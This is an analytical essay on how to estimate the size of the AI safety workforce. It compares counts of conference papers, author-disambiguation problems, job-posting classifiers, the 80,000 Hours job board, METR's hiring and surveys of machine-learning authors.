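A 2026 count covered a smaller and more selective set of papers. Researchers gave a language model the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of the most capable systems
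- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It judged 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, to be about safety.

| Year | Safety share | Papers judged to be about safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
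| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. This should affect the number of papers more than the share, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the work. The researchers published the instructions, the results and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone who finds the boundary too loose or too strict can check individual papers and redraw it.

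*Whose Safety?* found a similar trend, with safety rising from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It covers ten conferences, including the same three, and also uses a language model to sort papers, with a separate class for reliability and explainability. This agreement suggests that the result does not depend on one set of instructions to the model. But the two counts share many papers and use nearly the same boundary for the field, so most faults in that boundary would affect both.

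Conference papers are a poor guide to some parts of the field. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 dealt with interpretability and 457 with alignment training. Only 26 dealt with policy and governance, and only nine with AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Much safety research comes out as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts, so a researcher could work full-time on AI control for years without appearing in the count.

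The available counts differ by a factor of about five in the share of papers they assign to safety.

| Count | Papers considered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toner and Acharya, papers in AI clusters | About 1.9 million | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | About 2.25 million | About 45,000 | 2% |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2020–2025 | 102,329 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | 2.8% |
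| *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Three-conference count, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

ETO's definition is broad, but it does not produce the highest share because its pool of AI articles is much larger. Most of those articles apply AI in other fields or come from less selective venues, where safety may be a less common subject.

The trends also differ. ETO reported a share of about 2% in both of its first two releases, while the share at the leading conferences rose rapidly. Both can be true, because ETO's definition includes robustness, bias and explainability, which were established subjects well before 2019 and may have grown at the same pace as AI research. The conference counts put most of that work in other categories, so they start near zero and mainly reflect the growth of research on large, general-purpose models.

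### Should fairness, robustness and explainability count?

Adding ethics would more than double the count in *Mind the Gap!*, from 2,874 papers to 6,442. Whether to include robustness research matters just as much. The largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's count, with 4,406 of the 15,197 papers, deals almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of that cluster relevant to safety. Under the definition in *Whose Safety?*, much of it would probably go into the reliability class, which covers the robustness of narrow models such as image classifiers.

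Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for defining AI safety broadly. They think that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers with other reasons for working on it, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt existential risk a reason to resist safety measures. They also see AI safety as continuing a long tradition of engineering safety, including work on aircraft and medicines. In the papers they reviewed, the most common concern was how models perform on noisy or unusual data.

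That finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because "robust" was one of the three words in their search. They also acknowledge leaving out online forums and many preprints, which certain safety communities rely on heavily. Their review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work on safety exists outside the existential-risk community, but it cannot show what proportion of the whole field that work makes up.

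People who prefer a narrow boundary usually want to know how much work goes into a particular problem. A funder deciding whether to support research on controlling very capable AI learns little from a total that includes methods for explaining credit scores. Toner and Acharya had this difficulty with reward learning. They included papers on robots that learn by imitating people, but called the decision borderline because much of that work did not seem to be developing richer reward functions (the formulas that score how well a system is doing). They also thought much of the research in the reward-learning clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

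But a researcher's motive does not reliably predict whether the work will prove useful. Learning from human feedback, which appears in the same robotics clusters, later became a standard way to train chatbots to follow instructions. A 2015 count based on motive would have left out some of the research behind it.

*Whose Safety?* raises a different objection to the narrow boundary, that it determines whose suffering counts as a safety problem. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. The method partly explains this result. The language model had to put each paper into a single class, and its instructions placed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias was very unlikely to be classed as safety. A second finding doesn't depend on how papers were classified. Of the 254 papers focused on race, in any class,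 only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. This is good evidence that researchers who study race and those who study safety use different vocabularies.

Researchers can avoid judging each paper's subject by sorting papers by source. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treated all 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences as AI ethics. For safety, they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 more, mostly from a list of 35 research groups. This works well enough for comparing the two communities, and they found that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But it would be a bad way to measure their sizes, because a safety paper at an ethics conference counts as ethics and the safety total depends on which groups are on the list.

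I would not expect the dispute to end in one agreed definition, because the two sides want the number for different purposes.

 Counts that report each topic separately are more useful to both, since readers can add up the topics they care about.

### When authors have a reason to say "safety"

Every method here relies on what authors write about their own work, usually in a title and abstract. If funders, employers or conference reviewers favour safety research, authors have a reason to describe other work as safety research. Critics call this "safetywashing", a word Ren and colleagues used in 2024 for improvements in general capability that developers present as progress on safety.

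Small changes in wording could noticeably change the count of safety papers. The three conferences accepted 11,505 papers in 2025 that the language model did not class as safety. If 1% of those had included enough additional text about safety for the model to class them as safety, the count would have risen by 115, or 15%, with no change in the research.

ETO requires safety to be an article's main subject, so a short passage on possible impacts is not enough. It is also less likely to count articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's requirement that a paper state a safety motive is easier to satisfy with a sentence in the introduction, although they read the full papers before making a final decision.

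Relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole rise at the conferences. Research on dangerous capabilities and on deception by AI models was almost absent in the early years, and much of it concerns abilities that earlier models lacked. Interpretability is harder to judge, because researchers were trying to explain neural networks long before most of them called it safety work. Readers could test this by comparing older and newer papers from research groups that now publish on safety, with the word "safety" and its synonyms removed. If they could not tell which papers were meant as safety research, much of the growth in those groups would be relabelling.

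## From published papers to working researchers

To estimate how many people work on safety from a set of safety papers, an analyst has to work out which papers share an author, decide how many papers make someone a researcher and over what period, and estimate the working time behind each authorship. Papers usually have permanent identifiers, but researchers have no universal equivalent. For that reason, *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026), a study of how much early-career scientists publish, concludes that nobody can currently determine the number of distinct researchers in the literature.

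### Matching papers to people

Author disambiguation means deciding which papers under the same or similar names come from the same person. Software usually does this by comparing names, employers, co-authors and research topics. It can split one person into several, which makes the count too high, or merge several people into one, which makes it too low.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, reports that one researcher, Lijun Sun, had five separate identifiers in OpenAlex, a large open database of papers. The team then checked prolific authors with matching names and found 164 cases where one person's record might have been split, but corrected only the 14 clearest. Under looser rules, they could not distinguish a split record from two people with the same name at the same institution.

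Common Chinese names are the hardest to match once romanised. About 87% of China's population shares the 100 most common surnames, and Chinese names usually have no middle name to tell people apart. Pinyin, the standard romanisation, also gives different characters the same spelling, so "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three different written names. A database merged hundreds of people into one "Y. Wang", who appeared to be the most prolific scientific author of 2011, with 11 papers a day.

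*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 65,241 Chinese physics papers by running the same matching method on author names in characters and in Pinyin. The method treated two records with the same name as one person if they shared a co-author or employer, if their papers were very similar, or if one paper cited the other.

| | Names in characters | Names in Pinyin |
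|---|---:|---:|
| Distinct names | 81,177 | 68,601 |
| People after matching | 106,411 | 99,222 |

Romanisation alone removed 15% of the distinct names. Even the figure of 106,411 people is probably too high. In a check of 80 pairs of records, the method never merged two people whose names were written in characters, but it failed to match a fifth of the pairs that belonged to one person, so it probably counted some people more than once. If nobody published under two names, there are at least 81,177 people. The true number therefore probably lies between that and 106,411, which is 31% higher.

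Manual checks can overstate the accuracy of author records. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of machine-learning researchers, checked the OpenAlex records of 100 randomly chosen authors and found that 96 contained only that person's papers. This check detects records that merge different people, but it misses authors whose papers are split across several records, because nobody looked at the other records. The sample also came from people who had published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers published there.

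Leibel was stricter and kept only authors whose records in OpenAlex and Scopus, a commercial database, almost completely agreed. To reduce errors from romanised names, the study also included only researchers based in North America, Australia, New Zealand and the 15 countries that formed the European Union before 2004. The same geographic limit would make a count of AI safety researchers more accurate but would exclude leading Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University.

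### What a two-paper threshold does

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* shows how much a minimum number of papers per author can matter. They studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. The 6,442 papers they analyzed, from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, had 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller don't describe disambiguating author names themselves, so this total depends on whatever matching the conference databases had already done.

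They labelled authors the same way they had labelled papers. An author whose papers matched only safety terms was labelled "pure safety", one whose papers matched only ethics terms was labelled "pure ethics", and everyone else was labelled "mixed". They then dropped everyone with a single paper, because so many one-time authors made the network too sparse to analyse.

| Author's label | All authors | Authors with at least two papers | Share remaining |
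|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pure safety | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Pure ethics | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| Total | 20,690 | 4,564 | 22% |

Some of the other 8,401 pure safety authors may have stayed in the field. The number of safety papers at leading conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so many authors had little time to publish a second one. Others may have published a second paper in a journal or at a workshop, which the study did not cover, or at the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS, whose proceedings were not yet available.

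The size of the collection also affects the share of authors who appear only once. In the computer science data for *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), 70% of 5.3 million authors had at least two papers, compared with 22% here. An established researcher is more likely to appear only once in a collection limited to a narrow subject, a few venues or a short period.

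The 1,233 figure is also too low because authors with more papers are more likely to lose the pure safety label. Of the 3,483 papers that matched a safety term, 609 (17%) also matched an ethics term. If each paper by a safety researcher independently had the same chance of matching an ethics term, 68% of researchers with two papers would keep the label, but only 15% of those with ten. Some of the terms are ordinary words, such as "validation" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. The 2,328 mixed authors therefore probably include many of the most productive safety researchers. Adding them all to the 1,233 gives 3,561, which is too high because a mixed author may have written mostly about ethics.

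### One field or two

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations, meaning links between two people who wrote a paper together, were within safety or within ethics. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

These three percentages fit a network with only two groups, in which 46.9% of links join two safety researchers, 36.2% join two ethics researchers and 16.9% cross between the groups. But mixed authors made up 51% of the people with at least two papers. The calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign each to one group. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two groups.

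The separation is still substantial among the authors the study covers. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about 51% of links would have been within a group. The divide is weaker by another of the study's measures. Chains of up to five co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

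The single total of 20,690 authors combines two groups that seldom write together, safety and ethics, and 35% of the authors have only the ethics label. A list built from well-known safety researchers and their co-authors would miss many of these ethics-only authors. Separate totals are more informative, with 13,426 authors having some safety content and 11,056 having some ethics content. Adding these totals gives 24,482, which is 3,792 more than the actual number of authors, because it counts authors with both kinds of content twice.

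### Why most authors appear only once

Most authors in almost any collection of papers contribute very few of them. Lotka's law describes the pattern:

number of authors with X papers = C ÷ Xⁿ

C is the number of authors with exactly one paper, and n, which is usually about 2, sets how quickly the number of authors falls as X rises. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese fitted the formula to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. He set C to 80 and found that an n of 2.3 fitted best. The formula then gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about six with three. Continuing the series gives a total of about 115 authors, of whom 70% posted once.

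| Minimum number of posts | Authors who qualify under the fitted formula |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 115 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 |

McAleese also describes the 80 as everyone who had posted in the period. Under that definition, all the numbers in the table would be smaller, but the 70% would not change because it depends only on n. If n were 2, the share of one-time authors would be 61%. In Roytburg and Miller's data the share is 78%, which corresponds to an n of about 2.7.

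The numbers fall smoothly, with no gap between regular researchers and occasional contributors, so the data cannot show where to set the threshold. Someone with one post may still work on safety full-time and publish elsewhere. An analyst who wants to exclude occasional contributors needs other evidence, such as job titles or survey answers.

### Choosing the period

A longer period gives people more time to reach the threshold, but it also includes more people who have since left. If 1,000 people publish on safety each year and a third of them are new each time, a six-year list would contain about 2,700 names. Roytburg and Miller's total has this problem because it counts someone whose only paper appeared in 2020 the same as someone who published in 2025.

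An analyst can instead count only people who have published recently. Leibel tested windows of two and three years. The shorter window is better at identifying people who are active now, but Leibel pointed out that it favours those who publish often. A safety researcher who spends three years on one difficult project would drop out of the count despite working full-time.

### Larger teams and fractional counting

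The number of authors can rise even if the number of papers does not, because papers now have more authors. A rearrangement of Leibel's formula for the length of a publication list shows the connection:

distinct authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the average paper at two general AI conferences had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. If a field produced 1,000 papers and each author wrote 1.5 of them on average, that change would raise the number of authors from about 1,670 to 3,000. A few papers have far more authors. One computer vision paper had 100 because it summarised research competitions, and such papers usually list every member of the participating teams.

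Larger teams add fewer new authors if the extra places on papers go to people who are already publishing, because each author then appears on more papers on average. In five areas of science, engineering and health, Leibel found that researchers who started in 2011–2014 had 39–62% more authors on their papers than those who started in 1996–1999, and appeared on 22–46% more papers in their first ten years. Larger teams can therefore help more people pass a two-paper threshold without any increase in individual output. The main analysis covered only people who published for at least ten years, and a supporting analysis only those who published for at least five, so neither shows how many of the extra places went to one-time authors.

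Fractional counting corrects for team size by dividing one credit among the authors of each paper. In the simplest version, five authors get 0.2 each. Because authors rarely contribute equally, Leibel started from a formula that uses their order on the paper. For the author in position i on a paper with n authors:

share = (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

On a five-author paper, the first author gets 46% of the credit and the second gets 26%. Leibel then reassigned the second-largest share to the last author, who typically contributes more than the middle authors. By this measure, early-career researchers' output changed by between −9% and +8%, depending on the field, so larger teams account for nearly all of the growth in their publication lists.

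Fractional counting helps to separate main contributors from people who had a small part in several papers, but it does not produce a headcount. The credits always add up to the number of papers, however many people share them. An estimate of working time needs one more figure:

FTEs = papers per year × years of full-time work per paper

The 2,874 pure safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection average 479 a year. That output would represent about 240 FTEs if each paper took half a year of full-time work, or about 960 if each took two years. Both work times are invented, because publication records don't show how long a paper took. A publishable paper may also take more work now than it used to, as Leibel suggests, in which case the same output would represent a larger workforce.

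### Checks against staff lists

Italy is an unusually good place to test author counts because its university ministry lists every faculty member at the end of each year. Abramo and D'Angelo (2022), in *How reliable are unsupervised author disambiguation algorithms*, compared a dataset built from that list with one that software had inferred from papers. To exclude occasional authors and people who had left, they kept only people whose first and latest papers were at least four years apart and whose latest paper appeared in 2020 or later.

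| Field | Researchers on the staff list | Researchers inferred from papers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biomedical research | 2,891 | 7,217 | +150% |
| Engineering | 5,554 | 7,873 | +42% |
| Mathematics | 2,055 | 1,805 | −12% |
| Economics | 3,784 | 1,540 | −59% |
| All fields compared | 31,989 | 49,908 | +56% |

Most of the extra people were authors who gave a university address but were not on that university's faculty. Some could be doctoral students or temporary researchers, whom a broader count would include, so the 56% is partly due to a difference in definition. The inferred dataset also left out faculty members who had published nothing in the period.

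The ratio varies too much between fields to provide a standard correction. If a count based on papers found 1,000 safety researchers, the biomedical ratio would imply about 400 people on staff and the economics ratio about 2,460.

Smaller checks show how many known researchers a count can miss. *HelioIndex* (2025), a directory of researchers who study the Sun and the space around it, relies on ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. Its compiler, who works at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, identified 34 government colleagues who should have been in it and found that seven (21%) were missing because they had no ORCID identifier or had not linked all their papers to it. Younger scientists were more likely to have complete records, so a count based on ORCID can make a field look younger than it is.

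*Canadian Publications in Library and Information Science* (2024) worked in the other direction, from a list of librarians and academics to their papers. The first search found no publications for 2,169 people on the list. A manual search then found publications for 865 of them, leaving about 1,300 with none. Many of the remaining people were probably practising librarians whose jobs did not require research, but a count based on the first search alone would have missed the 865.

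There appears to be no published check of this kind for AI safety. Someone could do one by listing the technical researchers on the staff pages of the organisations in McAleese's 2025 list, then checking what share of them appear in an author count. The result would show how well the count covers recognised safety organisations, but not universities.

### People who leave no papers

Lotka's law cannot fill this gap because its formula is undefined for zero papers. *The Research Production of Nations and Departments* (2017) mentions a model by Koski, Sandström and Sandström that estimates the number of non-publishers by assuming that output follows a particular statistical distribution. The model might work for a university department where everyone is expected to publish, but it is less suitable for AI safety, where a productive researcher may have no papers because an employer keeps the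 results internal.

Roytburg and Miller's count, like other conference counts, leaves out governance researchers who write only policy briefs and engineers who build tests for a company's models.

Forum posts would add some of these people, but an analyst would then have to match forum accounts to the names on papers, and some forum authors use pseudonyms. The reader who checked the forum's top authors against McAleese's 2022 list could place "janus" at the safety company Conjecture but could not place "nostalgebraist".

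## Job advertisements and employee profiles

Many people who work on AI safety never publish, but most have jobs, and their jobs leave records such as job postings and online employee profiles. Data companies collect these and sell them in bulk. Postings show which jobs employers advertised over a period, while profiles show who says they hold a job on a given date.

A job advertisement usually lists duties, so it's fairly easy to judge whether the work is relevant, but it doesn't show whether anyone was hired. An employee profile shows that somebody has the job, but may give little more than a title and an employer.

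### How CSET counts AI developers

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of CSET used job advertisements and employee profiles from Lightcast, a labour-market data company, to estimate how many people in the United States build AI systems. They define an AI development job as one that requires specialised knowledge or skills and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This covers designing, training and deploying models, and writing the software around them.

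The experts who labelled postings by hand asked whether each job contributes directly to building AI and whether it requires technical AI skills. They counted a job if it clearly contributed, or if it might contribute and clearly required the skills. This rule is slightly broader than the written definition, which requires both contribution and skills. CSET counts, for example, a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator.

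Rathinam and Kinoshita started with 56,000 postings, some chosen at random from all US postings and some from those that mentioned AI or machine learning. Experts labelled 1,023 of them and found 230 AI development jobs. The team then wrote more than 60 rough labelling rules, the same weak-supervision approach that ETO used for articles. Some rules looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model's answer to a question. Software combined the results into provisional labels for 50,000 postings, which the team used to train a classifier.

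They tested it on 108 more postings that they had labelled by hand.

| | Classifier selected | Classifier rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI development jobs | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| Other jobs | 7 | 56 | 63 |

The published results table swaps the two totals, but its percentages are correct only with the totals as given here. Precision was 86% and recall 96%. Because the test used so few postings, the true precision on similar material could be from about 74% to 93%.

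The classifier selected 331,445 of all US job postings from 2025 (0.8%) and 1.6 million of those from January 2010 to February 2026. If it were as accurate on all postings as it was in testing, the true number for 2025 would be about 298,000.

The test results probably don't hold for the full dataset, because AI development jobs made up 42% of the test but less than 1% of all postings. As with ETO's classifier, nobody knows this classifier's error rate on the full dataset. If it wrongly selects 0.1% of other postings, the true number of AI development postings in 2025 is about 304,000. If it wrongly selects 0.4%, the number is about 174,000. Reading a few hundred of the postings it selected from the full dataset would narrow this range a lot.

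### From postings to workers

Rathinam and Kinoshita did not classify people's profiles one by one. They went through the occupations in Lightcast's data and made the same calculation for each:

AI developers in an occupation = people employed in it × share of its postings that are for AI development

About 52% of data scientist postings were for AI development, so 100,000 employed data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. The share was 94% for machine-learning engineers. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, roughly 0.3% of US workers.

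This assumes that postings and existing jobs have the same mix. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI roles. The assumption fails if one part of an occupation is growing faster than the rest. In an invented occupation with 10,000 workers, 500 build AI. Each year employers replace 10% of each group, and they expand the AI group by 40% and the other group by 5%. They therefore post 250 AI jobs and 1,425 others. AI jobs make up about 15% of postings, so the formula gives about 1,490 AI developers, about three times the real number.

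The choice of years matters for the same reason. AI development jobs were 0.3% of postings over the whole period but 0.8% in 2025. Rathinam and Kinoshita do not state which years they used to calculate the shares in their formula.

Job postings also cover managers poorly. Vice presidents of engineering and data managers are prominent in the estimated workforce but not among the postings. Rathinam and Kinoshita plan to examine whether this reflects a gap between the workers employers have and the ones they want. It may simply be that companies promote many managers from within and don't advertise those jobs.

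### Why other methods find millions

CSET's earlier *US AI Workforce Brief* selected occupations involved in AI development and counted everyone in them. Rathinam and Kinoshita applied this method to the same data and got 80 million postings and nearly 28 million workers, both at least 50 times the new figures. About one US worker in six would be included in the 28 million. CSET also used a version of the method on 6.8 million jobs in China and classed more than 30% of them as AI-related.

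The occupation method counts one American worker in six because it includes people who might be able to build AI, not just those who do. Its results are easy to link to official data on pay and education, but it can miss people who build AI in an occupation that isn't on the list.

Other researchers, including teams at Stanford, Brookings and the OECD, count postings that mention AI skills. Usually, a posting is counted if it mentions any one skill from a long list. As CSET points out, this includes jobs that only involve using AI tools, and the count can jump when employers start mentioning a fashionable technology.

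ETO's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* explains that CSET has since moved PATHWISE, its public tool for tracking technology workers, to the new classifiers. Comparing PATHWISE figures from before and after the change could give the false impression that the American AI workforce had shrunk by more than half.

### Looking for AI safety jobs

The occupation method doesn't work for AI safety because the field has no official occupation code. Searching for the word "safety" also returns factory inspectors, road engineers and social media moderators.

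Job titles are also a poor guide to who works on AI safety. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertised a research post as *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a title that doesn't mention safety. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* lists an OpenAI job called "Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats" under AI safety and policy. In *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, someone building a job board for the field describes how hard it was to tell safety roles from ordinary AI roles, even from the full postings.

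CSET's definition would also split the field awkwardly. It would count an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests as an AI developer, but not a governance analyst. Someone who tests models at METR is a borderline case. Rathinam and Kinoshita list benchmarking among the specialised skills, so the tester would count only if a labeller thought that testing at least "maybe" contributes to development.

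A bigger problem is that safety jobs are rare. The 2025 figures imply about 41 million US postings that year. Suppose 1,000 of them were for AI safety. A classifier that found 900 of those and wrongly selected only one in 10,000 of the others would return about 5,000 postings, and more than four-fifths of them would not be for AI safety. Running CSET's classifier first and then looking for safety jobs among the 331,445 postings it selected would work better. At the same error rate, only about 33 postings would be wrongly selected, though the first step would remove most of the governance jobs.

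A safety classifier would also need training examples. The 80,000 Hours job board has thousands, but a classifier trained on them would reproduce one organisation's opinion of which jobs matter.

An employee profile may not show whether a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic studies deception in models or makes training runs faster. People who move from a safety team to a product team at the same company may not update their profiles.

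Coverage varies by country too. *Green AI Skills*, by the European think tank interface, uses data on 616 million people from Revelio Labs, which collects public profiles and job postings. These data can only include people who have left some trace online, so a ranking of countries by number of safety profiles would partly reflect how many of their researchers use LinkedIn.

McAleese's counts and *How much technical talent is there?* both drew on LinkedIn, but nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety researchers based on bulk profile data and checked against staff lists.

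### What the 80,000 Hours job board shows

The 80,000 Hours job board avoids the problem of definition by having staff choose the jobs. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. The staff acknowledge that they got better at finding jobs over the years, which may explain some of the rise. They also think they may miss good roles at companies and in government, because they work most closely with other non-profits.

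*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses the board's AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. If Zurek's category matches the one in the earlier figures, the board has listed about 125 such jobs a month since the start of 2025, and growth has slowed to around 20%.

The postings came from 540 organisations. Zurek sorted fewer than half of them by type of employer, using the skills that 80,000 Hours had tagged.

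| Employer | Postings | Tagged "research" | Most common tag |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | Information security (49%) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 47% | Research (47%) |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | Policy (55%) |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | Research (86%) |

Only 43% of postings in the whole dataset had the research tag, so the total of 3,654 is a better measure of the wider field than of researchers. Universities account for only 6% of postings, although they produce much of the published research. Professors recruiting doctoral students to work on topics such as interpretability probably don't think to notify 80,000 Hours.

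The number of postings is a poor guide to the size of an employer. Anthropic had 253 postings and the UK AI Security Institute had 215, while McAleese's 2025 list gave 40 technical FTEs for Anthropic and 50 for the Institute. One reason is that nearly half of Anthropic's postings were for information security, but even its roughly 99 research postings outnumber the 40 researchers. McAleese's figure may well be too low, as some of his readers thought. Three years of postings also include jobs that people took and then left, and Zurek notes that employers sometimes advertise one job twice or hire several people from one posting. Employers also fill some jobs without advertising them, which she thinks is especially common for senior roles.

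The board's listing rules also change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. On a board with 100 AI jobs and 100 others, removing 40 of the others would raise AI's share from 50% to 62.5% with no change in the number of AI jobs. That number is more reliable than the share, though it still depends on which jobs the staff decide to list.

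### Why 1,100 ÷ 519,000 is not a useful ratio

McAleese's 1,100 safety FTEs equal about 0.2% of CSET's 519,000 AI developers, but this is not the share of people in AI who work on safety, because the two figures measure different things. McAleese counted working time around the world in 2025, while Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers in the United States in March 2026. McAleese's total also includes about 500 FTEs of governance and other non-technical work, which CSET's definition mostly excludes, and the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who fall outside CSET's US estimate.

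Fixing some of these problems changes the answer a lot. If half of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs are in the United States and each represents 1.5 people, that makes 453 people, or 0.09% of the 519,000. Both assumptions are invented, and the 453 would still leave out most university researchers because his list misses them. A proper ratio would need one set of US jobs in which the same labellers identified the AI development jobs and, among those, the safety jobs.

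Even then, 519,000 may be the wrong denominator, because it includes many data scientists and data engineers, most of whom are presumably not trying to build more powerful general-purpose models. McAleese objected to Todd's figure of 100,000 for much the same reason.

### Vacancies, pay and METR's search for staff

Vacancies and high salaries, which people often cite as evidence about the AI safety workforce, indicate a shortage of workers but not the size of the workforce. A field of 200 people and a field of 20,000 could each have 100 jobs that employers can't fill.

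*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter, mentions more than 300 open AI safety roles on the board. If the board adds 100 to 125 roles a month, the average listing stays up for roughly two and a half to three months. If employers took twice as long to hire, the board would list about 600 open roles, even with the same number of new jobs each month.

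One new job can also produce several vacancies. Suppose METR creates a post and hires someone from Redwood Research. Redwood then replaces that person with someone from a university, and the university hires a new graduate. The three employers have advertised three jobs, but the field has grown by only one person.

METR is the best-documented case of an employer that says it can't find enough people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports on a Business Insider article based on a visit to METR's Berkeley office in July 2026. METR then had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that she would ideally make the team many times larger, but that it was held back by a lack of talent, not money. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said he would be very happy if the whole field grew tenfold.

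The claim about money is plausible. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR advertised the research post at $250,000 to $450,000 a year, so $71 million would pay for about 158 years of work at the top salary, before benefits and other costs.

METR's staff describe a shortage of talent, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" for a run of good hires, including researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts can be true if many people apply and few meet METR's high standard. METR's *Careers* page describes take-home tests, technical interviews and an in-person trial that usually lasts about two days. When METR's staff talk about a shortage, they mean a shortage of people who could pass these stages and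 would accept the job.

Applicant numbers can overstate the size of a field when the same people apply for many positions, whereas vacancies can understate it. The low acceptance rates of research fellowships can mislead for the same reason as applicant numbers.

METR's pay seems to have risen, as would be expected if good candidates are scarce. An older, undated METR posting offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. In September 2026, *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post highly critical of METR, quoted a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist. Because these are different jobs, the figures can't be used to calculate a rate of increase.

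It is also hard to tell how much of the pay reflects a shortage of safety researchers specifically. METR recruits from the same pool as the AI companies and advertises base salaries that compete with theirs. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay is similar but doesn't include shares. If the companies raised their salaries, METR would probably have to follow, even if the number of safety researchers had just doubled.

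Comparing pay across the whole field would be even harder, because many employers don't publish it. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*, an analysis of job vacancies, found a salary in only about one posting in four.

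## Surveys and estimates of people on no list

Surveys can collect information that papers and LinkedIn profiles rarely show, such as how many hours a week researchers spend on safety. The results are shares, such as 10% of respondents working on safety. To convert a share into a number of people, an analyst needs a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers choose whom to invite.

Suppose a survey's organisers invite all 20,000 authors on a list, 3,000 reply, and 300 say they work on safety. If the people who replied resemble those who did not, about 2,000 people on the list work on safety. If the organisers had instead posted a link on a forum and 300 safety researchers had answered, they would know only that the field has at least 300 people. An estimate based on a list covers only the people on it, so a list of conference authors leaves out most governance researchers.

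### Surveys of machine-learning authors

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part in the survey. The survey defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than at improving what the systems can do. In 2023, 70% of respondents who were asked thought society should give such research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. A researcher could hold this opinion without ever having worked on safety.

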